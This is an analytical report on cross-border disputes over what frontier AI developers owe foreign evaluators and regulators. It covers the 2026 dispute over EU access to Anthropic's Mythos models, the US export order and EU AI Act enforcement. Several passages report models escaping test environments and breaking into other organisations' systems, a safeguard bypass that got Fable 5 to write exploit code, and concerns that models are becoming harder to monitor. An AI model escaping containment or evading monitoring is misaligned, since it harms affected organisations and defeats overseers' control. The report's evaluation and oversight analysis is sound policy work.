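# Cross-border dispute resolution over AI developers' obligations to foreign evaluators and auditors

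## What developers owe to foreign evaluators and what the disputes are about

Governments and private bodies test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for dangerous abilities, and check whether the companies that build them (the developers) follow their own safety rules. Many of the leading developers are American, while many of the bodies that want to examine their models are based elsewhere. When a developer and an evaluator in different countries disagree about access, data or findings, both countries' laws may apply, and it is often unclear who could decide the dispute.

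In a case from September 2026, Henry de Zoete, director of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the latest model from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic had described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays reporting by Politico. The White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

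The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the request had been dropped by 11 October. That month, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all.

The reports describe AISI's access as voluntary and the American intervention as a request. A 2026 executive order had already provided for the US government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner", but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes that preview as voluntary too. So on the public evidence, AISI lost its access, and apparently regained it, without anyone invoking a legal duty.

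### Who asks for access

AISI is a government evaluator that tests by agreement. Its American counterpart was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Such an institute depends on the developer's goodwill and, when the developer is foreign, on that of the developer's government too. Narayan conceded this when he said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

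A regulator is in a stronger position because a statute lets it make demands of developers. The main example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

Private evaluators and auditors work under contract. The two terms overlap in ordinary use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. It uses "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A laboratory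 that measures how well a model writes malicious code is evaluating the model. If it also checks whether the company followed its own release procedure, and vouches for its finding, it is doing an auditor's work.

### How much an evaluator can see

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, such as chatbots that anyone can query. The disputes concern the information and systems that developers don't make public. Brundage and colleagues sort deeper examination into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how far an outsider can trust the result.

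An AAL-1 audit covers one system and typically takes a few weeks. The auditor sends inputs to several versions of the model and sees the outputs ("black-box" access), can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The paper estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 but describes this estimate as very uncertain. The auditor can discover that a model produces working exploit code, but can't discover a second model that the company hasn't disclosed, because at this level the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them.

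AAL-2 takes months and may cost $1 million or more. The auditor now sees part of the model's internals, testing logs, records of how the developer allocated its computing power, and the unredacted safety case (the developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough). The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, reruns a sample of the developer's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get.

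At AAL-3, auditors can in principle examine everything over several years, including all models in full ("white-box" access), the training data, internal messages about safety, and any decision they choose. Full access includes the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Developers guard these closely because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records across the hardware to catch a developer that is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this top level from arms control and have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

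In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, given investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones.

Each step up is harder for a foreign evaluator than for a domestic one. A team in London can query a model in California over the internet, but it can't as easily read internal records on the company's premises. The paper notes that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, while privacy law limits access to some datasets. An AAL-4 audit may also require security clearances. A foreign body that asks a developer for deep access is therefore often asking for the cooperation of the developer's home state as well.

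### Where an obligation comes from

A developer may owe access under a statute, a contract, a public promise or a treaty, and different people can invoke each.

Only the authorities that a statute empowers can use it to request information from developers. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A private auditor in Paris would have had no power under the Act to make the same requests.

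A contract can grant almost any access the parties like, but usually only the parties can enforce it, before the court or private arbitrators they have chosen. Brundage and colleagues describe the present contracts as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. AISI's arrangements with developers may look like these contracts, but whether AISI could enforce one would depend on its wording. The arrangements are usually described as "voluntary", which suggests that it could not.

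Developers have made many public promises, but these have little legal force. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, according to an early progress report by the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Ten countries and the EU were on the government side, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Any of those governments, or a journalist or shareholder, can put some pressure on a company by reminding it of what it agreed to, but that pressure did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1. A consumer-protection authority might treat a broken promise as deception of customers, but the claim would belong to that authority, not to the evaluator.

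Finally, treaties bind states. A treaty would apply to a developer through the law its own government passed to implement it, and the right to complain of a breach would belong to another state. Treaties on access to frontier models are still only proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one under which an international network of safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development. It would apply above a set amount of computation used in training. The proposals the paper reviews put the lowest such threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so even supporters of a treaty disagree widely about which developers would have obligations.

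### What the two sides disagree about

The most basic dispute is whether developers owe foreign evaluators access at all. In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* think the Act does not apply to these incidents, while a Commission official says it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Until this is settled, a developer can answer the Commission's request and still deny that it was obliged to.

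A developer may agree to give evaluators access but offer little of it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, but had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle arguments about scope quickly. If a company refuses without good reason, they think auditors should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. This remedy would give much less leverage to a foreign institute that has no signature to withhold than to an auditor whose signature the developer needs.

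Data can leak in both directions. Developers worry about their secrets, and they have reason to worry. When reporters asked in May 2026 how the Commission would protect a model once it had access, its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Evaluators worry about their test questions, since a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. Secure computing environments can protect both sides. Anthropic and AISI have tried one, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

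Developers and evaluators may also dispute the findings. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a test prompt can significantly change a model's score, and they cite AISI's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A developer that dislikes a result will therefore usually have a credible objection. People also disagree about what counts as a result. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Even a finding that both sides accept may go unpublished. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence conclusions, and would allow redacted reports for the public alongside full ones for the board and, in some cases, regulators.

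The remaining disputes are about whether the evaluator is fit to do the work. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. A European regulator that relied on an American test result would want to know whom the testers answered to. Developers can similarly object to a private auditor's skill, security or other clients. There is still little basis for settling such objections, because an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors is so far only one of the paper's recommendations.

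The source of the obligation changes what each of these disputes turns on.

| Dispute | Statute | Contract | Public promise | Treaty (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether access is owed | Whether the law covers this developer and model | Whether the parties agreed to it | Whether the promise extends to this model and this body | Whether the model exceeds the threshold |
| How deep it goes | What the regulator needs to check compliance | The scope clause | Usually left vague | The audit rules that states adopt |
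| What happens to the data | The regulator's duties of secrecy | Confidentiality and liability clauses | Usually left vague | Safeguards that states negotiate |
| Whether a finding is right or publishable | Court review of the regulator's decision | Clauses on correction and publication | Public argument | The judgment of the international network |
| Whether the evaluator is qualified | Whom the law empowers or lets the regulator appoint | Whom the parties chose | Whom the developer admits | Which institutes states recognise |

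### What a state can do about it

International lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. The first is the power to make rules, which the EU used when it wrote an AI Act that applies to American developers active in its market. The second is the power to judge disputes, which allows a California court to hear a British evaluator's claim that a San Francisco developer broke their contract. The third is the power to enforce, which ends at a state's borders unless another state consents. The European Commission can fine a developer and pursue the developer's property inside the EU, but its officials can't enter a San Francisco office and copy files without American permission. A state's rules can therefore bind a developer that its officials can't reach, and most methods of settling these disputes are attempts to work around this limit on enforcement.

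None of the press reports, legal commentaries and research papers named above mentions a case before an international court or tribunal. A case could still exist, because none of these sources is a search of court or arbitration registers. Arbitration is often confidential, and the British government declines to give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, as a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. The most advanced step visible in public is the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. The Commission says it has sent only these requests and is assessing the replies, while Bloomberg's sources, relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, expect formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027.

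## The 2026 dispute over European access to Claude Mythos

From April to September 2026, the European Commission sought access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Commission had no legal power to require access when it began asking. In June the US government temporarily barred Anthropic from giving foreigners the newest version without a licence, and in August the Commission's powers over developers took effect. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing the model.

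### April and May: Anthropic chooses its partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. About 50 organisations received it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary.

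*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for limiting access. The model's ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Its partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and checking and repairing them was taking longer than finding them. Every new user added some risk that an attacker would gain access to the model before those flaws were repaired.

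Britain's AISI got early access to Mythos Preview despite being a foreign evaluator. It found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reports that nobody else in Europe had early access. Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He said AISI had a track record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Schaefer also reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds, so the choice may not have been Anthropic's alone.

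The Commission and its supporters in the European Parliament objected that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against the model, while leading American banks could. By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said in Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) that the company had briefed officials on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, but it had not let them use the model. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA.

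Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, spoke at the hearing and was less worried than the politicians. He said companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI then offered the EU access to a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in a letter to the Commission around 11 May. Schaefer identifies the model as ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber and says that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. The offer suited OpenAI commercially, but it also made it harder to argue that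 no EU body could be trusted with a strong cyber model. It did not prove that the same arrangement would be safe for Mythos.

### June: an offer, then an American order

At the end of May, Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a person close to the talks described the same condition to Pisonero Hernández and said the priority was now to agree on terms for "secure access" on the European side.

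Anthropic applied this condition to others besides the EU. On 2 June it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, and said that each would have to meet its security requirements before receiving the model.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both models were built on the same system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of the letter. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It also covered organisations incorporated abroad, and therefore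 bodies such as ENISA.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but disagreed with the decision.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

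Both grounds were open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered the whole world, including American allies. The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, although users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that argument and still finds the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any ruling.

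The order arose from a disagreement about a test result. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The American institute CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government then relented, but no independent party ever decided whether Amazon's finding had justified the order.

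On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to his letter, as reported in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these two models and future ones, and to report malicious activity.

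### July to September: from an offer to a test

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The same day, the Commission confirmed that the invitation to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and said it would intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

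On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was testing both models, but Regnier is quoted confirming tests only of Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber.

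ENISA waited about a week for Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, but more than three months for Mythos after Anthropic's offer. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI already had a working arrangement with ENISA by then. Anthropic was still negotiating its first, and the two sides had spent months on the nature and scope of the access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence.

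### What each side could have demanded

The legal position changed three times while the talks went on.

| Period in 2026 | The EU | Anthropic | The US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 11 June | Could request access but not compel it | Could refuse or set conditions | Could ask Anthropic to limit access |
| 12 to 29 June | Could request access, which Anthropic could not lawfully give to Mythos 5 without a licence | Could apply for a licence or challenge the order in court | Could penalise unlicensed access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 |
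| 30 June to 1 August | Could request access but not compel it | Could refuse or set conditions | Could ask for limits or try to impose a new order |
| From 2 August | The Commission could demand information and evaluate models under the AI Act | Could contest whether a demand was lawful | Could ask for limits or try to impose a new order |

Until August, the EU had little else to rely on. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the code is voluntary, and the company's promise at Bletchley was not legally binding. ENISA would also have struggled to enforce the June offer as a contract, because the two sides had not settled the terms of access.

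The American order was also narrower than the shutdown it caused. It named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. The company had made its offer to ENISA before Mythos 5 came out, when Project Glasswing was using Mythos Preview. The order's wording apparently allowed Anthropic to give ENISA the older model throughout June. Perhaps the European security arrangements were not ready, or Anthropic did not want to risk antagonizing the US government, but the public record does not establish either explanation.

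From 2 August the Commission had its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act and could fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes. These powers are meant for checking a developer's compliance and investigating serious risks from its models, but ENISA wanted to join a programme whose members use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. A successful formal demand would have let the Commission evaluate the model, but would not necessarily have given ENISA the right to use it for defence.

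Anthropic might also have argued that it had never placed Mythos 5 on the EU market, because it had given the model only to selected partners. The Commission would have had a good answer, because Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to users globally since 1 July, uses the same underlying model. Neither side had to make these arguments in public.

The American order ended 33 days before the Commission's powers began. If the order had still been in force, Anthropic could have received a European demand that it could not obey without an American licence.

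### Why ENISA waited

The lack of an enforceable right best explains the first two months. Anthropic could decide which outsiders to trust, and it trusted AISI before any EU body. The missing right mattered less once Anthropic made its offer, because the company had agreed in principle to what the Commission wanted.

ENISA waited another 101 days, from 1 June to Regnier's announcement. The American order was in force for only 18 of those days, so most of the delay must have had other causes.

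One issue was security on the European side, where the EU did not yet have a settled way of handling such models. The European Commission has since announced guidance on access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, which Techzine says should be ready by the end of 2026. An EU evaluation capacity is due to follow in 2027. Anthropic's insistence on safeguards was therefore reasonable, but that does not mean preparing them had to take all summer. ENISA received two OpenAI cyber models before the new platform existed, perhaps under lighter conditions.

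The other likely cause was the US government's influence, which did not depend on the order. Officials had opposed wider access in May, and Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with them after the order ended. The White House also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI complied but objected that this should not become the long-term default. When CEPS complained on 17 June that the EU was "queuing" for access and that Washington could close the queue overnight, it had the formal order in mind. Informal requests are probably the more lasting problem for foreign evaluators, because they leave no published decision to challenge.

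Public sources do not show how much each of these causes contributed. Nobody has published the security terms or explained what coordination with Washington involved. The parties settled the matter by negotiation, and no court, arbitrator or other outside body ruled on whether ENISA was entitled to access.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office's August powers helped. Regnier had said in May that once those powers began, the Commission would ensure it got access if needed. Anthropic gave ENISA the model within six weeks of the powers taking effect, and a company that expects a formal demand has good reason to settle first. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and access might have come in September anyway, once the security terms were settled and Washington had no objection. The powers also did not bring ENISA access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The Commission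 has credited its "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and, as The Next Web points out, has not said whether pressure made a difference.

This evidence is hard to interpret reliably without the correspondence between the two sides. Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA's access became public. Neither the company nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, or what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. It is not publicly known whether ENISA could object if Anthropic withdrew the model.

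## How a regulator's demand reaches a developer abroad, and who reviews it

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can legally demand documents and access from a developer on another continent, a power ENISA lacked in its talks over Claude Mythos. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A San Francisco developer that opens its chatbot to people in Lyon has placed the underlying model on the EU market. A model that the developer uses only internally generally falls outside the Act.

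A developer can avoid these duties by keeping a model out of the EU, but if it leaves later, the Commission can still fine it for past conduct. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, gives the Commission five years to do so. Each formal request restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, not counting time the case spends in court.

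### The representative in the EU

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the market. Only open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years, and give it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. The AI Office may write to the representative in addition to the developer or instead of it. The Commission can therefore send a demand to an office in Dublin, for example, without needing an American authority to deliver it.

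This arrangement lets a regulator deliver a demand but doesn't solve the problem of enforcing it. The representative holds the documentation, while the model's weights, the internal messages and the staff remain in California. Article 101 provides for fines on developers, not on their representatives. A representative that believes the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. The developer then needs a new representative to keep supplying its models lawfully in the EU.

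### From dialogue to a fine

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. A foreign developer therefore deals with one regulator rather than 27. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, but an outside evaluator that the developer has turned away has no such formal right. Under Article 90, a Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

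The AI Office normally begins with informal talks. It regards these "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission started this way with the summer's hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told officials about their incidents before announcing them publicly. A developer must report serious incidents but otherwise has no legal duty to answer questions at this stage.

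The Commission can next request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that the Act already requires the developer to keep, and for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", as reprinted in RGPD's *Article 91*. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The word "necessary" is the developer's main protection, because a court can review whether the Commission needed what it asked for.

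If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The implementing regulation adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. Brundage and colleagues reserved such full access for AAL-3, their second-highest level.

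The regulation also lets the Commission make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Switching it off keeps the test questions secret, but it also deprives the developer of a record that might show whether somebody had copied its weights.

Two other limits help the developer. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over weights if access through an interface would be enough. The Commission must also issue a decision that specifies the components it wants to access, the technical means of access and the deadline.

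The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must check their ownership, management and staff for links to developers, and review any contracts between the experts and developers from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on those grounds only if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

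The AI Office may need these experts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that only 40 of the Office's staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. The Office's officials also have no power under Articles 91 to 93 to enter a developer's premises. Mondaq describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview people, but it covers only certain AI systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model. Officials would still need American consent to use this power in California.

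Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. Both sides may prefer a settlement when they disagree about a test result and neither can prove its position.

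In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary grounds to find a breach. This power appears in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under two provisions of the Act that call for detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it take a model off the market and that the regulation only settles when it may do so. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

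Article 101 sets the maximum fine:

maximum fine = the higher of (3% × worldwide turnover in the previous financial year) and €15 million

For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Since the maximum depends on worldwide turnover, a developer with few European customers can still face a large fine. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, so most fines should be lower than the maximum.

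Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% or €15 million, for breaking the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer a request, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a required measure. A developer therefore can't reduce its exposure by refusing to cooperate. Mondaq gives the correct figure, but Christoph wrongly gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access.

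### The requests of August and November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday, 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, where he is a partner, represents model developers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported the requests on 26 August. The same day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, on requests sent that week.

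The Commission sent one set of requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It sent another set, about safety, to some of the developers of the most advanced models. It has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive the request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, which suggests that cooperating early can spare a developer a formal demand.

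The safety requests covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor models after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. British and American evaluators may benefit when the AI Office asks about these practices.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test these models but does not say that outsiders must do so. The requirement to use outsiders comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which allows exceptions. A developer that has not signed the code could therefore argue that strong internal testing is enough.

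The legal force of the first requests is also slightly unclear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, only a formal decision compels a company to reply, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer to a simple request. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request before it fines a company for not answering. However, Article 101 does not mention a second request and makes failure to comply with any Article 91 request punishable, so a cautious developer would answer the first request.

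On Friday, 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

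The questions about the incidents probably went out on 6 November, because the topics Virkkunen listed in her October speech (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match the August requests. Other sources date the questions to October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report from 14 October that the AI Office had requested information after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and Bloomberg also gives October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests in all, and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

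If these cases continue, the companies will probably rely on the exemption for research and testing. The Commission can repeat its argument about escaped models that affect the EU market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* applied that argument to the attack on Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another theory, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own internal research. Article 55 partly supports this theory because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. But the research exemption is worded as a limit on the whole Act, including Article 55. The Commission would have an easier case if the models were already on sale in the EU at the time.

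### Defending a case before the Commission

Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send preliminary findings and let the developer answer them in writing. The implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to respond and allows 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can request more time before the deadline if it gives reasons. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

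The developer also gets access to the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It sees every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A small group of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, provided they don't share it with the developer. Internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel stay closed, so a developer might never learn how strongly the panel's experts disagreed about its model.

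The developer's business secrets also have some protection. The Commission must not disclose them, but it can reject a claim that something is secret or decide that disclosure matters more than secrecy. In either case, it must warn the developer and allow a week for objections. The Commission can overrule an objection in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything. That should give the developer enough time to ask a court to block the disclosure.

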